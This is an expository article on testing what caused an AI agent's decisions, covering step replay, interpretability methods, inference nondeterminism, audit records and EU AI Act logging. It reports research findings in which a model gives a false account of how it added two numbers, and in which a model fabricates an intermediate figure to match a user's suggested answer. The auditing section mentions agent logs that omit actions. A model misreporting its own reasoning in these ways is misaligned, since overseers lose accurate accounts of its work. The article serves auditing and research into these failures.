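Reporting what percentage of a step's effect passed through later steps makes sense only if the direct and indirect parts of the effect have the same sign. For the retrieval in the table, both parts lower the outcome, and the percentage is 0.25/0.50, or 50%. The parts have opposite signs in the earlier case of a document that favours approval but prompts a later check to object, so a percentage would be misleading there.

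Mahale changes the formula to y = 0.2 × (retrieval) − 0.8 × (tool call). With the same values as before, the actual outcome is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

1. Under the original randomness, the tool call copies the retrieval. The outcome is −0.6 if the retrieval is 1 and 0 if it is 0, an average of −0.3. The effect is +0.30.
2. With the tool call held at 1, the outcome is −0.6 or −0.8, an average of −0.7. The direct effect is −0.10.
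3. The part through later steps is 0.30 − (−0.10) = +0.40.

The share of the retrieval's effect that passes through later steps is 0.40/0.30, or 133%. A step that acts only through later steps has a share of 100%, so ranking steps by this percentage would put the retrieval above it, even though part of the retrieval's effect was direct and in the opposite direction. The percentage grows without limit as the direct and indirect effects come closer to cancelling.

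Statisticians who study indirect effects have known about this problem since the 1990s. Mahale admits that he noticed it only after committing to a ranking based on the percentage. He therefore calculates the percentage only when both effects have the same sign, and reports how many steps that rule excludes. Most readers of an incident report would find the two effects, with their signs, more useful than any percentage. In this case, they show that the document made approval more likely directly but less likely through the check.

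### From planted chains to real agents

Shah's and Mahale's papers are both preprints that have not been peer reviewed, and both validate their methods on artificial runs. These tests show that the methods can recover an answer built into the run. A real agent takes far more steps and chooses from a huge range of possible texts. Mahale has not tested reusing the original run's randomness on a language model, and doing so requires a record of each random choice, which few logs contain.

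Shah's demonstrations use mock tools that return prepared results, whereas rerunning a real refund tool 100 times could send out 100 refunds. With real tools, an early step can also influence later ones by changing data outside the message history. If an agent cancels an order by mistake, the cancellation is recorded in both its message history and the shop's database. Deleting the message shows how much the agent reacted to reading about the cancellation, but the order is still cancelled. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that measuring the total effect requires going back to before the mistake, or changing the history and the database together. They cite a coding benchmark, ChainSWE, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each began from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

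Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main complaint is that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's and CausalFlow, has a reported measurement of how faithfully it restored the original run. In their own experiment, they saved a simulated environment at 24 points, restored five copies of each and continued all of them with the same fixed sequence of actions. The copies matched one another at all 24 points, but at 9 points they did not match the original run. That number rose to 20 when tools failed more often. The saved files had left out the position of the random-number generator, so the copies all used the same wrong random numbers, and comparing them only with one another would not have revealed the error.

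The final score was the same in every case, so the mismatch might not have changed any conclusion about what caused the outcome. But no language model was involved, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp don't know how such differences would affect one. Exact replay seems possible for many real runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) replayed 111 runs by coding agents and got an exact match for 80. Most of the others failed because a command had printed something unpredictable, such as a random token.

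Few organisations are likely to do any of this for an ordinary decision. Their monitoring tools display how long each step took and how much text it produced, and people may assume that the longest step or the final action mattered most. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether such rankings match the steps' causal effects. He predicted that they would match poorly, favour recent and wordy steps even after accounting for causal effect, and in some decisions rate the most influential step as negligible.

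He published the predictions and the analysis plan in advance, but as of his September 2026 draft he had not run the experiment to test them, because he had no access to a live system making regulated decisions.

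## Evidence from inside the model

Rerunning an agent from one step can show that its decision to approve caused the refund, but not how the language model reached that decision. The shop might learn that the order's age affected the decision without learning whether the model compared 40 days with 60 or approved because recent orders usually qualify. People with access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing each word. The model computes these in a series of layers, each building on the ones before it.

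Evidence from inside the model is most useful when a record names a factor that did affect the output but misstates how. Changing the inputs or the written reasoning can show whether a factor mattered, while changing the model's activations can sometimes show how it affected the output.

### Information the model has and information it uses

Researchers can fairly easily establish that a model has some piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a fact from the model's activations alone. A probe would probably identify gold-tier customers almost perfectly, because the tier is in the refund agent's prompt. But in the invented figures from the opening example, changing the tier while holding the refund rule in place moved approvals by only 2 percentage points, so the tier would be present in the activations but have almost no direct influence on the decision.

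To show that an output depends on a piece of information inside a model, a researcher has to remove or replace that information and see whether the output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model completes them with "Austin". The researchers found internal activity that corresponded to Texas, although the word "Texas" is not in the prompt. When they suppressed that activity and inserted the activity for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model completed the sentence with "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. They also found signs of a direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the one through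 Texas.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The same method gives the best-known example of a model that describes its own working incorrectly. It has four steps:

1. Train a "replacement model" that imitates much of the original using 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often responds to one recognisable concept.
2. Run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph.
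3. Remove the minor contributions and group related features by hand.
4. Suppress or replace features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel routes. One estimates the sum roughly, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95.

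When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same two routes. The model's description was partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but it used a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and to do sums by a separate process.

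Changing the numbers in the question would not expose the mistake. If 36 becomes 37, the answer becomes 96 under either method, so only the internal evidence shows which one the model used.

The researchers labeled the features by recording when each one was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These records show what a feature responds to, but not that the model relies on it. They tested reliance with an academic citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. The model correctly gave the year as 1995, and the feature for "6 plus 9" was active there too. When they replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" feature had only a weak direct effect on the year, and most of its influence passed through the later features for the sum.

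In another case, closer to what an auditor would look for, the user suggested an answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt said that someone had already worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, a number it got, according to the graph, by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. A planted-hint test could have shown that the suggested answer mattered, but the graph also shows that the model used it to produce a false figure in the middle of the working.

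The method leaves a lot unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the part of the graph that represents the difference. The replacement model also copies the original's attention to earlier words without explaining it. The graph for the cosine problem therefore can't show why the model used the suggested answer, and the graph for the citation doesn't show how the model worked out that it needed to add.

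Some of the checks are also not fully independent of the graph. The software fixes activations in the layers up to a chosen point, so certain effects in those layers must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as 1995 becoming 1998.

### Overlapping concepts and causal ones

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured presence and use on the same questions, showing how much the two can differ. They had a model answer each question twice, once directly and once after written reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations at the point of answering into features, which they treat as concepts, and then compared the concepts found for each answer.

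Suppose that four concepts are active in at least one of the answers, with these invented strengths:

| Concept | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

Three of the researchers' measures describe the overlap:

- Cosine similarity compares the two columns as a whole: (3 × 3 + 1 × 1)/(√14 × √14) = 10/14, or about 0.71.
- Jaccard similarity is the number of shared concepts divided by the number active in either answer: 2/4 = 0.5.
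- Recall takes the concepts active in the direct answer and divides their total strength after reasoning by their total strength before it: (3 + 0 + 1)/(3 + 2 + 1), or about 0.67.

The causal measure, Δp, is how much the probability of the direct answer drops when the researchers remove the shared concepts, here A and C. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, Δp is 0.60. If it falls only to 0.88, Δp is 0.02. The three overlap scores are the same in both cases.

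Across five models with up to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the overlap was generally high but predicted the causal effect poorly. Among the cases with above-median cosine similarity, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with about 50% if the two measures were unrelated. In early layers, more overlap sometimes went with a smaller effect. Removing the same number of other concepts changed the answer's probability very little, even when Wang and colleagues changed the activations by the same amount, so the effect of removing the shared concepts isn't just general damage to the model.

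A high Δp shows that the answer depends on concepts that are active with and without the written reasoning, but not that the written steps activated those concepts. It is therefore weaker evidence of faithful reasoning than Wang and colleagues take it to be. They also kept only questions that the model answered the same way with and without the reasoning, which excludes every case where the reasoning changed the answer. The score varies with the layer where it is measured, sometimes by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

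They also looked at what some of the shared concepts stood for. Some concepts that strongly affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning, and some of what the model wrote matched none of its strongest concepts.

### Which internal contents a model can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation for such gaps. They find that a model can put only a small part of its internal activity into words, and that it can act on information outside that part.

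A tool called the Jacobian lens identifies this part. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later, on average over 1,000 varied prompts. The lens ranks words by *W J h*, after a rescaling step. Here *h* is the activations at some layer, *J* is the average rate at which the final layer's activations change when *h* changes, and *W* turns final-layer activations into a score for every word. Averaging over prompts picks out words the model is generally ready to write, not only those it is about to write in one context.

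The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

This is not very surprising, because they built the lens from effects on the model's words. In a more informative experiment, they took each concept's full pattern of activity, which they had found without the lens, and split it into the part the lens captures and the rest. The captured part made up a median of 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5% of trials, and in none once they stopped the new concept from re-entering the captured part.

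The same contents also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those contents changes the answer to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5.

Other tasks do not depend on the reportable contents, even when they need the same information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in various languages and swapped the language, for instance from Spanish to French. They also gave it passages with lines of a fixed length and swapped lengths in the forties for ones in the sixties.

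| Task | Is the language or length visible through the lens? | Does the swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | yes | yes |
| Name a famous author in that language | yes | yes |
| Continue the passage | yes | no |
| State the length of the lines | yes | yes |
| Continue the text, breaking the line in the right place | no | no |

After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, yet it continued the Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. The lens showed the word "Spanish" about as clearly during the continuation as in the other tasks, but the continuation didn't depend on it. In the line-break task, by contrast, the model broke lines at roughly the right length, so it must have used the length in some form, but the lens showed no number.

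When the researchers asked for the line length, the number appeared in the lens and the model reported it correctly. This shows that the model can retrieve the length when asked, but not that the same internal contents determined the line break. If a refund agent handles easy comparisons in a similar way, asking it afterwards why it approved a refund would prompt a new computation. The resulting answer could state the order's age correctly and still be poor evidence of how the age affected the decision.

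It is unclear how far this extends. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will depend on the reportable contents. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. The researchers cannot make sense of some of its readings. The main experiments use Anthropic's own models. *J-Space*, a walkthrough on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but this is well short of an independent replication.

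### Whether another analyst would reach the same conclusion

Every such experiment involves choices about how to search the model, what to remove and how to measure the result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much these choices matter for circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections that are supposed to explain a behaviour. He used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 32,491 such connections, and a standard task in which the model should continue "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to" with "Anna".

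He varied seven choices: the search objective, the method of removing a connection, the altered prompts used for comparison, the measure of success, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit. Fixed code then turned each circuit into one of nine claims about where the behaviour mainly happens (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread.

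The flip rate is the chance that two of these analyses, picked at random, give different claims. If *n* analyses give a particular claim and *N* is the total number of analyses, the flip rate is 1 − Σ*n*(*n* − 1)/(*N*(*N* − 1)), summed over the claims. It was 73.2%, compared with about 89% for an even split over nine claims. The most common claim was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers (41.1% of analyses), followed by the claim that it is mainly in late layers (28.5%).

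| What the analysts agree on in advance | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| How to remove a connection | 70.1% |
| How to measure success | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The last row is the fairest measure of whether analysts would agree on where the behaviour happens. It is well below the headline figure because much of the disagreement was about circuit size. But it also averages in very large circuits, which always led to the same claim. For circuits of up to 2,000 connections, the flip rate at a fixed size ranged from 34% to 58%. Random circuits of matching size had a flip rate of 38.2%, compared with 27.1% for the real ones, so the search does better than random selection.

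Mahale tested whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right and found that their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is evidence against the defence that different circuits are equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. He proposes that anyone who presents a circuit as evidence should also report what share of defensible analyses supports the same claim.

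The study tested one small, old model on one task. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and 52% of those that did used the same measure of success. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the study on a second model but had not done so by August 2026.

The result counts most against broad summaries, such as "this decision happens in the early layers". It bears less directly on a claim like "replacing this feature changes 1995 to 1998", because another researcher can make the same replacement and check. But the outcome of such an experiment can also depend on its settings. In one set of swaps by Gurnee and colleagues, doubling the strength raised the number of successes from 76 to 101 out of 192, so a failed swap may only mean that it was too weak.

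In his work on agents, Mahale cites the 73.2% figure as a reason to resample an agent's steps instead of removing them. The figure seems to be weak support for that, since agreeing on a removal method lowered the flip rate by only 3 points. He argues more convincingly that agreement between analysts is not enough either, because "evidence could be perfectly stable and still track the wrong thing".

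### Leaving a trace of the computation in the text

These methods need access to the model, but most readers see only its output. Belay proposes making an internal state leave a detectable signal in the text, which he calls computational provenance. He used the toy networks described earlier, whose arithmetic passes through two recorded states.

1. Trusted software reads the state as the network uses it and stores it in an authenticated record.
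2. Other software checks the record and selects one of 16 wording patterns, one for each possible value of the first state.
3. The system writes short reports from a template with 24 variable words. At each position it chooses among eight alternatives, such as "Here" and "Now", and the pattern makes four of them slightly more likely.
4. A detector compares the words with all 16 patterns and names a state only if one pattern fits clearly best.

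The signal comes from many small preferences. Each run produces eight reports, which together contain 192 word choices. In a hypothetical case where the favoured words came up 60% of the time instead of 50%, a run would contain about 115 of them instead of 96. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

Belay compared pairs of runs that reached the same answer through different internal states. A detector identified the right states in all 128 pairs of a public test and all 128 of a sealed one. The result was the same for a simple network and for one built from transformers, the design behind current language models.

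The demonstration is narrow because the networks had built-in states and were trained on what each state should be. Software reads the state and produces the wording pattern, so the evidence is only as trustworthy as that software and its secret keys. A signed log entry could record the same value more simply. The pattern's main advantage is that it stays with the text if someone separates the text from the log.

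The signal also identifies a state without showing what difference it made. In Belay's matched pairs, switching from one state to the other did not change the answer. He knows the state matters in general because the answer did change when he set the state to other values. Applying the idea to a refund agent would first require finding an internal state that determines refunds, and his probes had failed at the equivalent task even in a toy transformer.

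## What a record must contain for causes to be tested later

Most of the tests described so far involve rerunning the system, either on a changed request or from a chosen step. An auditor can do that for a refund the agent approved six months ago only if the shop stored the necessary information at the time. Storing the prompt and the random seed (the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices) is often not enough to reproduce the output.

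### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. The same prompt often produces different text on different runs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why.

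The first part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals.

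The order of the additions varies because the batch size varies. A server processes requests from many users together, and the kernels (small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) divide up their sums differently depending on how large the batch is. The refund agent's request can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy afternoon than at night, although no text from other customers' requests enters it. Many engineers assume the order varies because a chip's parallel cores finish at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical.

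Such differences usually don't matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. Mahale reports that Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts, which first diverged at the 103rd token. With special kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

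The variation can affect final answers as well as wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a program for running language models, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%) changed. So if a shop edits a refund request, reruns it once and gets a refusal, the edit may not have caused the refusal.

Users of commercial services have even less control. Shah notes that some leading models don't accept a temperature setting, so his software measures how often an unchanged replay repeats the original action. Mahale adds that nobody should report an effect smaller than the variation between unchanged replays. If unchanged replays approve a refund 97 times out of 100 on one day and 94 times on another, a drop of 2 approvals after deleting a document is little evidence that the document affected the decision.

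### What deterministic serving costs

SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running models, both have a mode meant to stop the batch from affecting the output. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta, lists the models on which the developers have checked it, and warns that it may reduce performance.

Other things besides the batch can vary between runs. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared 784 pairs of results for each model, checking whether the raw scores for the next token matched exactly. The two results in a pair could differ in any of four ways:

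- the other requests in the batch
- how the server split up a long prompt
- whether the model wrote the preceding text itself or received it as part of the prompt
- whether the server reused stored calculations from an earlier request

On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched on all 784 pairs. On Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of checked models, it matched on 209 with one set of attention kernels and 447 with another. A mismatch in the raw scores could change the text, but doesn't necessarily do so.

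The third kind of difference matters for agents because when a tester restarts a run from step 5, the model receives as input text that it originally wrote one token at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, one SGLang configuration matched perfectly across different batches but matched on only 3 of 384 pairs of this kind. A log entry showing that deterministic mode was on therefore doesn't guarantee an exact replay.

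These modes are also slow. Xin and colleagues measured the time per token at 1.59 to 6.34 times normal for SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times for vLLM's. Newer research systems report much lower costs, though in each case the developers tested their own system:

- Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but fix in advance the settings that the server would otherwise choose according to the batch. This takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. The results repeat only while those settings stay the same, so a record would have to include them.
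- *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time.
- *CoRun* (2026) also controls the shape of the computation, and processes 15% to 324% more text in the same time than batch-invariant kernels do.

*LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs a deterministic answer can cut the output of its whole batch by 56%, which may be why people have mostly used deterministic modes for debugging and verification. The newer systems could change that for organisations that run their own models, but those that rent a model through a provider's interface are limited to what the provider offers.

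### Four levels of record

Mahale started with the effects an investigator might want to estimate, then worked out what the record of an agent's run would have to contain to estimate them. His specification has four levels, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the record allows | For the $80 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0: filed today | monitoring the system as a whole | the shop can describe how its agent works in general, and has whatever log entries it chose to keep |
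| 1: reconstructable | putting the steps of one decision in order | an auditor can see the lookup, the rule search, the decision and the payment |
| 2: replayable | changing one step and rerunning the rest with the original randomness | an auditor can test whether this refund would have gone out under a different rule |
| 3: contestable | checking and disputing a claim about the cause | the customer's expert can repeat the test and see how uncertain the result is |

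The EU's AI Act requires level 0 of companies that provide high-risk systems. Mahale thinks that most monitoring tools already reach level 1, and that the question of which component caused an outcome can be answered only at level 2.

Requiring a level 2 record for every causal test seems a little too strict. With a level 1 record and a working copy of the agent, the shop can still resample steps as Shah does, or change the order's age to 70 days and compare approval rates. It needs level 2 to test what would have happened to this particular refund under the same random draws, and to separate a step's direct effect from its effect through later steps.

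Even a level 3 record would not show what caused the refund. Mahale says that a conforming record makes attribution possible, but that its accuracy is a separate question. He has not tested the specification on a live system, and no provider has attempted to meet it.

### The twelve requirements

Requirements 1 to 4 make up level 1, 5 to 9 add level 2, and 10 to 12 add level 3.

| Function | What the record needs | Question that fails without it |
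|---|---|---|
| Order and content | 1. An identifier for the run, a number for each step, and the step whose output it used | Which earlier steps should stay fixed when a tester changes this one? |
| | 2. The type of each step, such as a model call, retrieval or tool call | What kind of change makes sense here? |
| | 3. Each step's inputs and outputs, or a cryptographic hash of them with the content still retrievable | What would have happened if this step had produced something else? |
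| | 4. A fixed rule, with no model in it, that determines the outcome | Did the outcome change, or only the scoring? |
| Randomness | 5. The key behind each step's random numbers | Would this run have gone differently with the same random draws? |
| | 6. The probabilities from which the model sampled | How much of the effect passed through later steps? (Without them, the estimate is less precise.) |
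| Software and hardware | 7. The versions of the model, software and chip, and whether the batch could affect the output | Did the tester's change cause the difference, or did the equipment? |
| Tools and outside state | 8. Whether each tool is safe to run again | Which steps did the test have to leave out? |
| | 9. The outside data each tool read, and when | Would the agent have acted differently in the same circumstances? |
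| Retention | 10. Storage for as long as the system's documentation | What caused a decision that somebody disputes years later? |
| | 11. One party responsible for the whole run, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds which part | Did the cause lie in another company's part of the run? |
| Reporting | 12. Effects with their signs, and a count of the cases where a ratio was undefined | Did a step push the outcome in both directions? |

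Requirement 4 is easy to meet for refunds, since the payment either went out or didn't. It is harder to meet for whether a reply was polite. Software would probably use another model to judge that, and the measured effect of the step would then include inconsistency in that model's judgments.

Most of the requirements change how the shop labels its data more than how much it stores. Mahale considers requirement 5 the most important to adopt early, because engineers can include it with no extra effort while designing the system but cannot add it to old runs.

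### Giving each step its own random numbers

A generator normally produces random numbers in a fixed sequence, and each choice takes the next one. If a tester changes something and the agent then makes a different number of choices, later choices get different random numbers than they did in the original run.

Suppose the sequence is 0.62, 0.15, 0.48, 0.33, 0.91. The agent first writes a search query, using one number per word, and then uses one number to decide on the refund, which it approves if that number is below 0.7. These figures are invented.

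1. In the original run, the query has three words and uses the first three numbers. The decision gets 0.33, so the agent approves.
2. The tester edits the query step, and the query now has four words. The decision gets 0.91, so the agent refuses.

The agent had a 70% chance of approving in both runs, so the longer query did not affect the decision. The result changed only because the decision received a different random number. An investigator who compared the two runs would wrongly blame the query.

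Under requirement 5, the software calculates each step's random numbers from the run's identifier, the step's number and the number of the rerun. The decision is step 2 in both runs, so it gets the same random numbers however many words the query has. Without this, a tester who means to keep the original randomness actually uses fresh randomness. In Mahale's four-step chain, this gave an irrelevant step the same score as the decisive one.

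The rule doesn't seem to cover an edit that leads the agent to run an extra search. The decision then becomes step 3, and its random number changes. Testers would need some way to recognise step 3 as the same decision.

### Matching two runs word by word

Two runs can pick different words even when they share a random number. To choose a word, software can line up the candidates on a scale from 0 to 1, give each a stretch as long as its probability, and pick the word whose stretch contains the random number. The table shows three possible first words for the agent's reasoning, again with invented probabilities.

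| Word | Original run | Altered run |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve" | 0.4 (from 0 to 0.4) | 0.2 (from 0 to 0.2) |
| "Check" | 0.3 (from 0.4 to 0.7) | 0.3 (from 0.2 to 0.5) |
| "Refuse" | 0.3 (from 0.7 to 1) | 0.5 (from 0.5 to 1) |

Both runs produce the same word if their shared random number is below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.5, or above 0.7, which happens 60% of the time. "Check" is equally likely in both runs, but the range of numbers that produces it has shifted, so 0.6, for example, gives "Check" in the original run and "Refuse" in the altered one.

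If the record includes the original probabilities (requirement 6), the tester can keep the original word whenever the altered probabilities allow it. "Check" and "Refuse" are at least as likely as before, so the tester always keeps them. "Approve" is half as likely as before, so the tester keeps it half the time and otherwise replaces it with "Refuse". The runs now agree 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 80% of the time, and the altered run still produces each word with its altered probability. This method is called maximal coupling, and no other method makes the runs agree more often.

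Mahale illustrates the gain with a vocabulary of 32 words. When the two runs' probabilities differ by about 18% in total, maximal coupling gives 82% agreement and a shared random number gives 41%. The probabilities are artificial, so these figures don't estimate agreement in real models. Agreement under maximal coupling depends only on how far apart the probabilities are, while agreement under a shared random number also depends on the vocabulary and on how the probabilities changed. In one of his comparisons, agreement under a shared random number fell from 63% with 32 words to 0.44% with 100,000.

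The 82% chance of a match is for a single word. If the probabilities differed that much at every word, the first ten words would all match only about 14% of the time (0.82^10). Better coupling makes the estimates more precise, but the two runs could still soon produce different sentences.

### What a replay cannot restore

Mahale wants replay software to block tools with irreversible effects, such as the refund payment, and to log each blocked call. A stand-in tool can return the original result as long as the agent makes the original call. But if the altered agent tries to refund $60, the record contains no result for that call, and the tester has to invent one.

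Requirement 9 covers the outside data that the agent's tools read during the run, such as the order's age on that day. But an altered agent might look up something the original never did, such as the customer's previous refunds. To answer that lookup correctly, the shop would need a copy of the whole database as it stood at the time.

A shop that rents a closed model has no copy of the model's weights. Once the provider withdraws that version, the shop can't rerun a request on it, even with a complete list of the software and hardware used. Testing the request on a newer model shows only what the newer model does. If a customer disputes a decision, it makes sense to run the main tests while the original model is still available.

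Storage also limits how much an organization can keep. Mahale expects requirement 6 to be the most expensive and the most likely to be dropped, though he has not measured the costs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per probability, a full set of probabilities takes 400 kilobytes for each token, or 200 megabytes for a 500-token decision. Keeping only the most likely tokens would take far less space. Someone who can still run the exact model can recalculate the probabilities with one extra pass per step. The stored copy is most useful when the model is no longer available, but then the tester can't run an altered branch either.

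### Claims that missing records leave undecidable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out when an auditor should decline to give a verdict. The method applies to claims that every action of some kind followed a policy. Before reading any records, the auditor fixes the policy, the period, the records that would settle the claim, who writes them, and the rule for deciding. There are three possible verdicts:

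- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records show that they cover every action and that each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. For one email, the firm has lost the log that would show any approval. Somebody may have approved it, so the auditor can't decide whether the firm's claim is true, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. In another case, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. A valid signature doesn't show that the agent logged every email. The auditor can't decide about the fourth email either, because a person might have sent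 it from the same account.

Zhao proves that if two possible histories would leave identical records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, no reliable rule can decide the claim from those records. This also applies to claims about causes. For the age and tier systems described earlier, nobody can tell from either log whether an order was approved because it was recent. If the shop has since deleted its system, nobody can submit the test order that would distinguish the two systems.

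Zhao recommends catching omissions with a second record that neither the agent nor its operators write, such as the mail gateway's log. Zhao cites an experiment in which linking a log's entries with hashes exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28. Zhao has not yet tested the full auditing method.

To protect privacy, Zhao advises keeping only the fields the decision rule needs in the second record. That works when the auditor has fixed the claim in advance. It is harder to apply to a record meant for causal tests, because the factor that mattered may be one nobody thought of, such as a customer's threat to post a bad review. A shop that deletes customers' messages protects their privacy but may also delete the only trace of what caused the refund. Logging a hash of the message doesn't solve this, because a replay needs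 the message itself. Mahale asks for long retention and leaves open whether it is compatible with EU data-protection limits on storing personal data.

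## What the law asks to be recorded and explained

Replayable records take planning and storage, so many organisations will probably keep only what the law requires. It requires several things that sound similar: a log of what a system did, a description of how it works, and an explanation of a decision. An organisation can often supply these without finding out what caused an output.

Most of these laws would not apply to the shop's refunds. An AI agent that decides on loans is a better example, because both the EU and the US regulate credit decisions.

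| Legal text | What it asks for | Does it ask what caused the output? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | automatic logs of events | no |
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | a description of the system's design | no |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision | in some cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 73(6) | an investigation after a serious incident | yes, by implication |
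| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | partly |
| US Regulation B | the principal reasons for refusing credit | nearly |

### What the AI Act requires a log to contain

Article 12 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

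Mahale read the provisions behind each purpose and found that all of them concern the system as a whole. A bank might use its log to spot a sudden rise in refusals, which would help with all three purposes, even if the log didn't show which document led the agent to refuse a particular applicant. The Act lists no minimum contents for logs of credit decisions. It lists them only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that matched and the people who verified the result. As Zhao points out, Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

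Annex IV requires technical documentation that explains how the software's components "build on or feed into each other". The provider writes this before the system goes on the market. The documentation might show that the loan agent always reads a credit report before deciding, but not whether the report affected the decision on a particular applicant.

Providers must keep the documentation for ten years, but providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for only six months at minimum. Financial institutions instead follow their existing record-keeping rules, which were not designed for tracing what caused an AI system's output. If several companies run parts of the agent, none of them has to keep the full record of a run.

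Authorities will be able to request the logs under Article 21. But since the provider mostly decides what goes into them, they may not help explain the decision.

### Standards that refer back to the law

A technical standard could fill in the missing detail. If the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write such standards for the AI Act.

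The Act leaves the details of logging to a standard. The Commission's request for that standard is 32 words long, by Mahale's count. It calls for specifications that cover "all elements referred to in Article 12" of the Act and lists no log contents of its own.

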